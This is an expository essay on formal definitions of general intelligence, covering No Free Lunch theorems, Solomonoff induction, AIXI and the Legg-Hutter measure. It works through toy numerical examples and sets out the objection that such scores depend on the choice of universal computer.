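# Formal definitions of general intelligence and which learning systems they count as general

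## What does a formal definition of general intelligence have to decide?

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar kinds. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people since the early twentieth century, and computer scientists have hoped to build it into machines since the 1950s. A formal definition states mathematically what a system must achieve, or how it must learn, to count as generally intelligent. It should apply to any candidate, whether a person, a rat, a neural network, or perhaps natural selection. Existing proposals draw on learning theory, which studies when a procedure can improve from data and how much data it needs, and the theory of computation, which studies what machines can calculate and how long it takes.

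Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some 70 informal definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Most describe an agent that interacts with an environment, succeeds at some goal there, and adapts when the goal or the environment changes. Legg and Hutter condensed them into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", while conceding that nobody can show that any one definition is the correct one. Formally defining intelligence is an example of what the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) adopts his four standards for an explication: similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. By those standards, one definition can be better than another without being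 the only correct one.

### Environments, weights and resources

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) makes the vague phrase "wide range of environments" exact with a framework that most later authors share. An agent and an environment take turns, with the environment supplying an observation and a numerical reward and the agent responding with an action. In the paper's Two Coins Game, the player guesses how many heads will show when two 50-cent coins land, and keeps both coins if the guess is correct. The player is the agent, the guesses are the actions, the landed coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. Mathematically, the environment is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, given everything that has happened so far.

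A formal definition must first decide which environments to include. One environment is clearly too few. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess had changed, Garry Kasparov would still have played formidably, while IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would have been useless until people intervened. But the set of all possible environments is too large. Most have no finite description, so no computer could run the test, and most have hardly any structure for an agent to learn. Legg and Hutter therefore include only computable environments, those whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. These can include tosses of a fair coin, because the probabilities are computable even though the individual outcomes are not.

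Infinitely many environments remain, and nobody can spread equal weight over an infinite list, so a definition has to give some more weight than others. The expected answer to the familiar test question "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" is 10, from the rule 2k. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers, but then 58. An examiner who accepts only 10 is giving more weight to environments that follow the first rule.

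A definition also has to decide how much experience and computing time to allow an agent. Suppose one agent earns a reward of 0.9 in every round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Which agent is better therefore depends on how much experience the definition allows. Computing time matters too, because a method can need very few observations and still require more calculation than any physical machine could perform.

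### Policies, learners and outer processes

A definition also has to specify whether it classifies policies, learners or outer processes. A policy is a fixed rule that maps what has been observed so far to the next action or prediction. A learner is a procedure that turns data into predictions or actions and improves with more data. An outer process produces learners, and the main examples are natural selection and neural network training. In the Two Coins Game, "always guess one head" is a policy, and with fair coins it wins half the time. A player who keeps count and switches to 0 or 2 when the coins look biased is a learner, but also follows a policy, because a fixed rule determines the guess for every possible record of past tosses.

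Whether a neural network counts as general can depend on whether the definition is applied to the trained network or to the procedure that trained it. A network trained to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs is a narrow policy once training stops. The same procedure would have produced quite a different classifier from different photographs, so the procedure may be general even though the network is not. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that large language models can learn a new task from their input text after training has ended. In that case the frozen network is itself a learner, and training is the outer process that produced it.

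Ebtekar and colleagues describe a toy model of evolution in which each creature's genes make it compute one fixed function, and a creature dies when it gives a wrong output. No creature learns, yet the population changes in response to its history. Showing that this process is general therefore doesn't show that the creatures are. Conversely, creatures may be general even if the process that produced them is not. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, notes that human minds and bodies evolved under the demands of a few particular environments, yet humans can play the piano and do linear algebra.

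### Judging by outcome or by mechanism

An outcome criterion depends only on how well a system performs across environments, while a mechanism criterion depends on how the system learns. Legg and Hutter's framework uses an outcome criterion. Its agent is any function from histories to actions, and could be a program, an incomputable function or a person pressing buttons.

Chollet gives a reason to care about mechanism. A lookup table can store every situation in its training data with the right action, and treat a new situation like the nearest stored one. With unlimited training data, such a table can master any video game. More data raises its score, but it never gets better at situations unlike those it has stored. Chollet concludes that skill at a task known in advance cannot demonstrate intelligence, since developers can produce that skill with enough data or built-in knowledge.

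A defender of the outcome criterion can reply that the table would fail if the test included environments too varied to sample densely. That seems right, but nobody can run infinitely many tests. Any judgment about the untested environments has to rely on some view of how the system learns, so even someone who accepts the outcome criterion will want to use the system's mechanism as evidence.

A definition must also decide whether to credit a success to the system or to its developers. If an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, Chollet credits the engineer. He distinguishes the ability to handle situations new to the system from the ability to handle situations new to both the system and its developers. A criterion based on outcomes ignores how the system came to succeed unless that history is explicitly included, and applying such a criterion consistently can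 give odd results. Chollet observes that biological evolution already fits widely accepted definitions of intelligence, and that people don't call it intelligent because it is too unlike a human being.

### No Free Lunch

A definition of generality has to give some problems more weight than others. By the No Free Lunch theorems, if every possible problem has the same weight, no learner beats any other on average. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the original versions in the 1990s for supervised learning, in which a learner labels new cases after seeing labelled examples.

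*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the idea with an example in which someone predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on the earlier days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Each rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. A rule that predicts tomorrow will be like today therefore has the same overall record as a rule that predicts the opposite.

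A larger example, from Ebtekar and colleagues, requires only counting. An unknown function f maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range, so there are 19 inputs and 19 possible outputs for each. A learner observes that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

Sixteen inputs remain unobserved, and each could have any of 19 values, so 19^16 functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. If f(0) = 0, fifteen inputs are still open, which leaves 19^15 functions, about 15 quintillion. Every other value of f(0) leaves the same number, so the functions that fit the data split evenly over all 19 answers at 0, and likewise at every other unseen input. In general, with n inputs, k outputs and m observations, k^(n−m) functions fit the data, and k^(n−m−1) of them give any particular answer at an unseen input.

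*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) states the result as an error rate. When all functions are weighted equally, any algorithm gets on average a fraction (k − 1)/k of the unseen cases wrong, which is 18 out of 19 in the example. The rate counts only unseen cases so that, as *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) explains, a learner gets no credit for repeating its training examples.

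Most people would still guess that f(0) = 0, because f(x) = x fits the data. But another rule, which takes the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, also fits the data and gives f(0) = 9. Preferring the first rule is an inductive bias, meaning a preference among hypotheses that fit the data equally well.

Restricting the hypothesis class, the set of rules the learner chooses from, is one way to build in such a preference. Straight lines, a₁x + a₀, form a class of 361 functions here, and only f(x) = x fits the three observations. The rules x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also number 361, and only the rival rule fits. Each class gives a definite answer, but the two answers conflict. If the learner admits all 130,321 polynomials up to the third degree, 19 of them fit, and they give 19 different values at every unseen input. Learning theory offers a reason to choose a small class, since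 a rule from a small class will probably do about as well on new data as on old, but it offers no reason to choose the lines over the other class of 361.

Ebtekar and colleagues use the same counting to show that learning to learn also needs a starting bias. Without one, the success of straight lines on past problems is no reason to expect a straight line next. Each problem can be treated as a single observation whose value is an entire function. There are 19^19 functions from 19 inputs to 19 outputs, roughly 2 × 10^24. After any number of solved problems, even a thousand straight lines in a row, each function is the next problem in equally many of the possible continuations. In general, if m of N problems are known, each of the k^n candidates for the next one belongs to k^((N−m−1)n) of the complete sequences that remain possible.

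The same limit applies to natural selection. Suppose the toy population starts with equal numbers of creatures for each function, and a creature survives only if it returns its input unchanged. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer those three inputs correctly, but only one in 19 of them survives a test on a new input, which is the rate expected by chance.

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, so picking the method with the best record on held-back data has no more formal justification than picking the one with the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think he assumed too much, because equal weights describe a universe in which the past carries no information about the future and nothing can learn. Lattimore and Hutter similarly object that, under equal weights, a sky that has been blue for a thousand years is as likely to be green tomorrow as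 blue. Wolpert answered that his critics must justify their own unequal weights, to which Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he never justified the equal ones.

A weaker theorem needs no averaging and is unaffected by the dispute. For any learner whose only input is data, there is a situation in which it does badly and another data-only learner does well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods take a second input, a hypothesis class chosen by the user. These methods can be the best available relative to that class, but the user then supplies the bias.

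No system, then, can succeed on every problem, so generality has to mean success over a favoured range of problems. Definitions differ in which range they favour. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that, in practice, a learner's success depends on how well its bias matches the problems found in the world. Chollet doubts that generality beyond a chosen scope is worth pursuing.

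### Description length and polynomial time

One option is to favour problems with short descriptions. A program is a finite list of instructions, which a computer stores as a string of bits. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given a suitable translator. The description length of an object, or its Kolmogorov complexity K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed universal computer. Lattimore and Hutter contrast a string of a million ones, which a few words can describe, with the record of a million coin tosses, which would probably take about a million bits to describe.

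Most strings have no short description because there are too few short programs to describe them all. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length can be shortened by more than ten bits. The same holds for functions. Nearly all of the 19^16 functions in the example are patternless tables, which is why weighting them equally gives such bleak results.

The other candidate is the problem that a learner can solve in reasonable time. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of its input size. For an input of size 60, a program that takes n³ steps needs 216,000 steps, while one that takes 2^n needs more than a billion billion. Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026), in *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, trace the idea that polynomial time captures feasible computation to papers that Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds published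 in 1965. An argument for this boundary is that it stays the same across reasonable computer designs, and that ordinary combinations of polynomial-time procedures also run in polynomial time.

Polynomial time matches everyday feasibility only loosely. A program that takes n^100 steps counts as tractable, though it is far too slow to use, and specialists in some fields consider even reading the whole input too slow. Ladha and colleagues defend equating tractability with polynomial time as plausible and stable, but they don't claim that these considerations settle the question. Learning theorists apply the same standard to data, and call a problem tractable when the time and data it requires grow at most polynomially with its size.

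Under the simplicity account, a system is general if it succeeds across all computable environments, with more weight given to those with shorter descriptions (as in Legg and Hutter's measure), or if its inductive bias approximates that weighting. Under the tractability account, a system is general if it performs nearly as well as possible over a wide hypothesis class with feasible amounts of data and computing time.

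## How can generality be defined by simplicity?

The simplicity account came from a theory of prediction. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff asked how to predict the next bit of a sequence knowing only that some computer program describes its source. He proposed using every possible program at once and giving shorter programs more weight. Marcus Hutter later added actions and rewards to define an ideal agent named AIXI. Legg and Hutter then used the same weights to score every other agent.

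### Weighting programs by their length

A prior is the weights that a predictor gives to hypotheses before it has any data. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, connects Solomonoff's prior to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every hypothesis that fits the observations, and William of Ockham advised against assuming more than is needed to explain them. A prior satisfies both maxims if it gives every hypothesis some weight and gives simpler hypotheses more.

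Equal weights depend on how one lists the possibilities, although they look more neutral. For example, "fair" gets a weight of 1/3 if a coin is listed as fair, biased towards heads or biased towards tails, but 1/2 if it is listed as fair or biased. Legg reports that weights based on program length change by at most a constant factor under simple regroupings like this.

To define the prior, suppose someone writes a program for a universal computer by tossing a coin for each bit. The chance of producing one particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ). The Solomonoff prior of a string x is the chance that the random program prints a sequence beginning with x:

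M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The prior's weights add up to at most 1 because no valid program may be the beginning of another. In Legg's example, a one-line program can print 1s forever. A program that prints the digits of π would be at least ten times as long, so the prior gives far more weight to the endless 1s.

The predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x). Only programs that have printed every bit correctly so far contribute to M(x). Each new bit removes the programs that got it wrong. The others keep their original weights, so their share of the total grows.

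Suppose that only four programs exist, with invented lengths of 3 to 6 bits, and that the data begin 1, 1, 0, 0.

| Program's output | Length | Weight | Share at start | Share after 1, 1 | Share after 1, 1, 0 | Share after 1, 1, 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 1 1 1 1 1 … | 3 bits | 1/8 | 8/15 | 8/11 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 0 1 0 1 0 … | 4 bits | 1/16 | 4/15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 1 1 0 … | 5 bits | 1/32 | 2/15 | 2/11 | 2/3 | 0 |
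| 1 1 0 0 1 1 … | 6 bits | 1/64 | 1/15 | 1/11 | 1/3 | 1 |

All four programs start with 1, so the first bit removes none of them. The second bit, also a 1, removes the alternating program. The predictor then gives a probability of 8/11 to another 1, because the program that prints only 1s is the shortest one left. The third bit is a 0, which removes that program, and the next 0 removes the one that repeats 1, 1, 0. Only the longest program is left, so all the predictions now come from it, although it started with a share of just 1/15.

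A source may also be random, in which case a surprising bit can count against a hypothesis without refuting it. The predictor multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what happened. Legg gives the example of a coin that is fair, two-headed or two-tailed, with equal starting weights. After four heads, the two-tailed coin is ruled out, the fair coin has a probability of 1/17 and the two-headed coin 16/17, so the probability of another head is 33/34.

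Solomonoff induction for random sources works the same way, but its hypotheses include every computable source. Each source ν starts with weight 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is its description length. Legg calls the resulting mixture ξ, and it differs from M by at most a constant factor.

### How large the errors can be

For a source with no randomness, a predictor that always predicts the bit with more weight makes at most K mistakes, however long the sequence. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight is at most 1 at the start and never falls below 2^(−K), because the correct program has that weight and never errs. In the example, the correct program has 6 bits and the predictor makes two mistakes. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* also puts the number of errors on the order of K.

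Solomonoff proved a more general theorem in 1978, which also covers random sources. Let μ be the true source, and let S_t be the expected squared difference, at step t, between the probability that the predictor gives to a 0 and the true probability of a 0. Then

S_1 + S_2 + S_3 + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) · K(μ).

Legg outlines the proof. The mixture contains μ with weight 2^(−K(μ)), so it dominates μ, meaning that it gives every string at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of μ's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most K(μ) ln 2, however long the string. A separate inequality for any predictor limits the summed squared errors to half the expected value of that logarithm.

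If the true source has a description of 1,000 bits, the sum of squared errors is at most about 347. An error of 0.1 or more in the predicted probability adds at least 0.01 to that sum, so the predictor should make fewer than 35,000 errors of that size over an infinite sequence. The theorem doesn't limit when those errors occur. It is also of little use when the source's description is longer than the available data, so *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* presents it as a justification for using the method on long sequences of low complexity. For sources without randomness, *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) bounds the sum of the unsquared errors by K ln 2.

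The guarantee weakens when only part of a sequence follows a rule. Suppose each bit at an odd position is unpredictable and the next bit repeats it, as in 00 11 00 00 11. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already shown that errors on the repeated bits shrink to zero. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) prove that for some computable partial patterns the errors still add up to infinity. The sum of the squared errors is finite, but their upper bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the pattern's program, while the bound in the original theorem grows only in proportion to K. They prove a much smaller bound, polynomial in program length, for patterns that a program can compute within a fixed time limit.

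All these results assume that the source, or at least the pattern, is computable. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) considers this a substantive assumption about the world that is hard to assess. A different guarantee avoids it by comparing the mixture with other predictors instead of with the truth. Suppose a predictor loses 1 point for giving the actual bit a probability of 1/2, 2 points for 1/4, and so on. On any sequence, computable or not, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of any given computable predictor by at most that predictor's K.

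Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains why the method works. The proofs need only dominance, which holds for any mixture that gives every computable source some positive weight. The limit on the extra loss for a source with weight w is −log₂ w, which equals K when the weight is 2^(−K). A mixture with different weights would also reach the truth eventually, but it would learn different sources quickly. This seems correct, and it means that the theorem gives more support for keeping every hypothesis than for preferring short ones. Preferring short programs helps only if the sources one meets tend to have short descriptions.

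### Adding actions

Solomonoff's predictor can't affect what it predicts. Legg's example of why this is too limited is chess, where a player who could foresee the opponent's replies perfectly would still have to find good moves. AIXI combines Solomonoff's weights with planning. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes its choice of action in round k as a single line:

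a_k = argmax_{a_k} Σ_{o_k r_k} … max_{a_m} Σ_{o_m r_m} [r_k + … + r_m] Σ_{q : U(q, a_1…a_m) = o_1r_1…o_mr_m} 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each q is a program that acts as a possible environment. It takes in the agent's actions and returns observations o and rewards r. The last sum adds the weights 2^(−ℓ(q)) of all programs that would produce a given history on the universal computer U. It excludes programs whose output doesn't match what has already happened, as Solomonoff's predictor does. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the agent's final round, m. The alternating "max" and "Σ" signs mean that the agent averages over what the environment might do and picks the best action at each future choice.

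This planning makes AIXI explore when doing so raises its expected total reward. Suppose two programs remain. In a 3-bit program, the left button gives a reward of 0.4 and the right button gives nothing. In a 5-bit program, the left button also gives 0.4, but the right button gives 1. The programs' weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so AIXI assigns the first program four times the probability of the second. With n rounds left, always pressing left gives a total of 0.4n. Trying the right button once gives 0.2 on average and reveals which program is true, after which the expected reward is 0.52 per round. With two rounds left, the expected total is 0.72 for exploring and 0.8 for staying with the left button. With three rounds left, it is 1.24 for exploring and 1.2 for staying, so AIXI tries the right button.

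The theorems about AIXI are weaker than those about prediction. Hutter lists it as proved that AIXI learns to predict correctly, and that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. In the long run, a variant of AIXI also earns as much reward as an agent that knew the environment from the start, wherever a general agent can achieve this. Hutter thinks AIXI is probably optimal in stronger senses too, but that remains a conjecture. Legg adds that a guarantee of rapid learning like Solomonoff's is impossible in some settings, because a wrong action, unlike a wrong prediction, can permanently shut the agent out of later rewards. AIXI is also uncomputable, so any machine can only approximate it.

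### Scoring agents

Legg and Hutter turn the same weights into a score. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ,

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. A common way to compare early and late rewards is to shrink each reward by a constant factor for every round of delay, but a factor of 0.95 makes an agent ignore most of what happens more than about 20 rounds ahead, and for any such horizon some task needs a longer one. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. Each environment then has its own schedule of payments, which determines whether a slow learner can catch up.

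The weights depend on how complex an environment is, and a complex environment need not be difficult. Legg and Hutter imagine an intricate world that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. They want the score to favor agents that expect simple explanations to be true, even though this expectation sometimes fails. In another of their examples, a man offers a player twenty banknotes one at a time and hands over each one if the player says "yes", but he shoots anyone who says "yes" to the thirteenth. Any sensible player would say "yes" by then, so a player who was not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might do better by surviving. Averaging over environments keeps such accidents from deciding the ranking.

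A toy version of the sum has three environments. Each lasts ten rounds and gives a reward of 0.1 per round for pressing the correct one of two buttons. The specialist has memorised an irregular list (right, left, left, right, left, right, right, right, left, left) and always plays it. The generalist starts with left, repeats a button that earned a reward, and switches after one that didn't. The description lengths are again invented.

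| Environment | Length | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right always pays | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Left and right pay in turn, starting with left | 6 bits | 1/64 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The irregular list pays | 12 bits | 1/4096 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.041 | 0.058 |

With equal weights, the specialist would have the higher average, 0.70 to 0.47. The simplicity weights put the generalist ahead, because the specialist's perfect score comes in an environment that counts for 1/256 as much as the simplest one. The generalist does very badly when the reward switches buttons every time, because it always presses the button that gave the reward last time.

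Legg and Hutter rank a series of agents by similar reasoning but don't calculate their scores. An agent that acts at random ranks lowest. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment and the machine can do nothing in the others. A basic learner ranks above both because it can exploit at least some regularity in most environments. It keeps a table of which action has brought the highest reward after each observation, and tries a random action a tenth of the time. A learner that remembers two rounds instead of one ranks higher, since it can discover, for instance, that alternating between two actions is rewarded.

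An agent that plans ahead ranks higher still. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a playground slide. Resting at the bottom in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k)/16. Climbing gives no reward, but the agent slides down in the next round and receives the full 2^(−k) for that round. An agent that always rests receives 1/16 in total, while one that alternates between climbing and sliding, starting with a climb in the first round, receives 1/3. A learner that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from its occasional random actions.

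AIXI has the highest possible score by construction, because the measure averages rewards with the same weights that AIXI uses to choose its actions. Its top score is therefore not independent evidence that the measure captures intelligence. The ranking of the simpler agents is better evidence, because most people would rank them the same way for reasons unrelated to AIXI. Legg and Hutter leave the human score open. People should do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for human senses, and some machine learning algorithms might score about as well as people.

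### Agents that are part of the world

AIXI models its environment as separate from itself, which causes difficulties when the environment contains other agents that are trying to predict AIXI. The convergence theorems apply only if the true environment is among the predictor's hypotheses. AIXI considers only computable environments, and AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses do not include a world that contains a second AIXI.

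*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to agents that are part of the world they model. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a whole universe that generates the agent's own actions and perceptions. The agent therefore predicts its own actions and learns about itself from them. As before, universes with shorter descriptions have more weight. To ensure that the true universe is among the hypotheses, the theory uses a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about the outputs of programs, including programs that consult the device themselves. Such agents can then form consistent predictions of one another, including predictions of each other's predictions.

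Because the prior prefers short descriptions, it favours universes whose agents resemble each other. A universe with two copies of one agent needs only one description of that agent and an instruction to run it twice, whereas two unrelated agents need two descriptions. Under this prior, an agent's own choice is therefore evidence about what similar agents will choose.

This matters in the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Suppose each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other earns 0. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect, because defecting earns more whatever the copy does. The embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. It is following evidential decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action that would be the best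 evidence of a good outcome. In causal decision theory, an agent considers only what its action would cause, so it defects. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential choice is rational for embedded agents, but philosophers dispute this.

They also prove that groups of their agents settle into an approximate equilibrium, where each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others. The ideal agent in the simplicity account therefore depends on which worlds the definition includes. An agent that is ideal for environments separate from itself may not be ideal for universes that contain it.

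### A high score or a preference for simplicity

The simplicity account can classify systems in two ways. On the outcome reading, a system is general if it has a high Υ. On the mechanism reading, it is general if its inductive bias approximates the Solomonoff prior. AIXI is general on both readings, but other systems can be general on only one.

Legg and Hutter, who judge intelligence by outcomes, leave computing time out of their measure, Υ. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. Υ does reward learning from little data, since an agent that needs more experience misses early rewards. Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but they suggest estimating it by generating random programs as test environments and giving the shorter ones more weight.

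An agent can score almost perfectly without preferring any hypothesis over another. For example, an agent could use a table that lists every possible history of up to m rounds and the action AIXI would take after each, then repeat one action forever after round m. The table is finite because each round has finitely many possible actions and perceptions. Total reward in any environment is at most 1, so the rewards after round m contribute less and less to the score as m grows, and a long enough table brings the agent's score as close to AIXI's as one likes. But the agent only looks up entries. Whoever compiled the table weighed the hypotheses, and the agent can't learn anything more once the entries run out.

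Conversely, an agent can have exactly the right bias and still score poorly, because the score depends on more than good prediction. If we replace every "max" in AIXI's formula with "min", the agent predicts from the same prior but acts to earn as little reward as possible. A less contrived example is an agent that predicts with the Solomonoff prior but considers only the next reward. On the playground slide, this agent rests at the bottom even after it has learned exactly how the slide works.

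The two readings also require different evidence. The outcome reading requires testing a system in many environments, or proving something about how it would perform in them. The mechanism reading requires finding out which hypotheses the system prefers when several fit its data, and then deciding how close to the Solomonoff prior is close enough. That decision is difficult because, as Sterkenburg points out, for any computable predictor one can choose a universal computer and finite limits under which the predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff induction. The mechanism reading therefore excludes no computable predictor until someone has fixed the computer and the standard of closeness on independent grounds.

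## Does the simplicity account depend on the language in which simplicity is measured?

Description length depends on the universal computer that runs the programs, because a single command on one computer may take pages of instructions on another. The usual reassurance is the invariance theorem. For any two universal computers U and W, there is a number c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_W(x)| ≤ c.

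The proof uses a translator that lets W run U-programs. Adding the translator to the front of the shortest U-program for x gives a W-program for x, so K_W(x) exceeds K_U(x) by at most the translator's length. A translator in the other direction limits how far K_U(x) can exceed K_W(x). The number c is the length of the longer translator, and it is the same for every x.

For prediction, the theorem is fairly reassuring, because changing the computer raises the limit on a Solomonoff predictor's total error by at most a fixed amount, which matters less as the sequence grows. But Sterkenburg points out that this depends on fixing the two computers before looking at the data. If the sequence comes first, one can choose a computer that makes the difference in the sequence's description length as large as one likes. For example, a computer could be built to print a particular record of a billion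 coin tosses from a one-bit program.

The invariance theorem gives a much weaker guarantee for Legg and Hutter's score, Υ. Each environment has weight 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so an extra 20 bits divides its weight by about a million. Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, notes that a finite number of environments determines all but a tiny part of any agent's score. Changing the reference computer can therefore change which environments determine nearly all of the score. A predictor can also recover from bad starting weights as data come in, but the weights in Υ never change.

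### Two computers that rank the same agents differently

The ranking of the specialist and the generalist from the earlier toy example can reverse. The specialist always plays one memorised list of button presses, while the generalist repeats whatever was last rewarded. Suppose a second computer runs the irregular-list environment when given the one-bit program "1", and runs any of the first computer's programs when given a 0 followed by that program.

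| Environment | Length on first computer | Length on second computer | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right always pays | 4 bits | 5 bits | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Left and right pay in turn | 6 bits | 7 bits | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| The irregular list pays | 12 bits | 1 bit | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Score on first computer | | | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| Score on second computer | | | 0.520 | 0.229 |

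The agents behave exactly as before, and no description length has changed by more than 11 bits, yet the specialist now scores more than twice as much as the generalist.

The second computer is a simplified version of one in Hibbard's paper. Hibbard proves that, for any chosen environment, some universal computer makes every agent's score equal to half its reward in that environment, plus an arbitrarily small amount. His computer runs the chosen environment from a one-bit program and requires a long string of zeros before any other working program. With eleven zeros, all other environments together add less than 0.001 to the score. If the chosen environment is chess, Deep Blue outranks anyone who plays noticeably worse chess, however versatile that person is.

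### Priors that prevent exploration

The choice of computer also affects how AIXI behaves. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" for any computable policy, such as always pressing the left button. This prior gives a weight of 1/2 to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The ordinary mixture of environments gets a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number.

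While the agent keeps pressing left, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture make identical predictions, so no observation can change their relative weights. If ε is 0.01, the agent stays about 99% sure that pressing the right button would end all rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, it therefore expects an average of less than 0.01 per round after pressing right, so if the left button gives 0.4, it will never try the right one. AIXI tried the right button with only three rounds left under the earlier prior, but under this one it wouldn't try it even with a million left.

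The agent's predictions about the actions it takes are all correct, because pressing the left button does give a reward of 0.4. But it never sees the results of the actions it doesn't take, whereas Solomonoff's predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter show that a dogmatic prior can keep AIXI following a policy that predicts only one bit in three correctly, which is worse than guessing. The threat of punishment has no effect if the agent cares only about its next reward, because the punishment comes later.

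Their other construction, for an agent with a fixed lifetime, uses a computer on which the first bits of each program scramble the agent's actions. Every course of action then has the same expected reward, so AIXI may choose any of them. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a version of AIXI with limited computing time from acting.

An agent's Legg-Hutter intelligence score depends heavily on which computer sets the weights. An AIXI built with a dogmatic prior can score almost the minimum when an ordinary computer sets them. Almost any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score close to the maximum if the right computer sets the weights. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

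They also show that AIXI's proven Pareto optimality doesn't set it apart, because every policy is Pareto optimal. A policy is Pareto optimal if no rival does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Suppose a rival seems to improve on some policy in this way. The two must respond differently to some history. One can then build an environment that reproduces that history, gives the maximum reward forever if the agent responds as the original policy would, and otherwise gives no reward. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't do at least as well in all of them.

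Together with Hibbard's theorem, this argument shows that the choice of universal computer can rank either of two deterministic agents above the other, provided that they at some point respond differently to the same history. For each agent, there is an environment that rewards its response and not the other's, and a universal computer that gives that environment half the total weight.

Leike and Hutter attribute AIXI's failures to a lack of exploration, which can be fixed. The agent BayesExp explores deliberately, and its average loss compared with the best policy shrinks to zero whichever computer is used to define the prior. A serious drawback is that BayesExp must take actions it expects to be very harmful or dangerous. Meulemans and colleagues mention another remedy, Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as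 if it were true. A contributor to the online discussion *aixi can be arbitrarily bad* replies that nobody would accept a dogmatic prior as the right one, and that a prior worth accepting wouldn't prevent reasonable exploration. This is plausible, but it relies on a standard for good priors that the theory doesn't provide. Better exploration also doesn't change the weights in Υ.

### Every predictor favours something simple

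Sterkenburg's objection applies to the mechanism reading, which judges a system by its inductive bias. Any set of probabilities can be turned into a description language by giving each hypothesis with probability p a codeword of −log₂ p bits, rounded up, so that the most probable hypotheses have the shortest codewords. Suppose someone assigns probability 1/2 to the odd cubic rule from the No Free Lunch example and 1/1,024 to f(x) = x. In the matching language, the cubic takes 1 bit and f(x) = x takes 10, so by that language's standard this person also prefers simple rules.

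Since this works for any predictor, Sterkenburg argues that the advice to favour simple hypotheses is empty until someone says which languages are legitimate. Ebtekar and colleagues, who defend Solomonoff induction, agree. They add that Solomonoff's prior can take any shape over sequences of a given finite length, depending on the computer used to define it.

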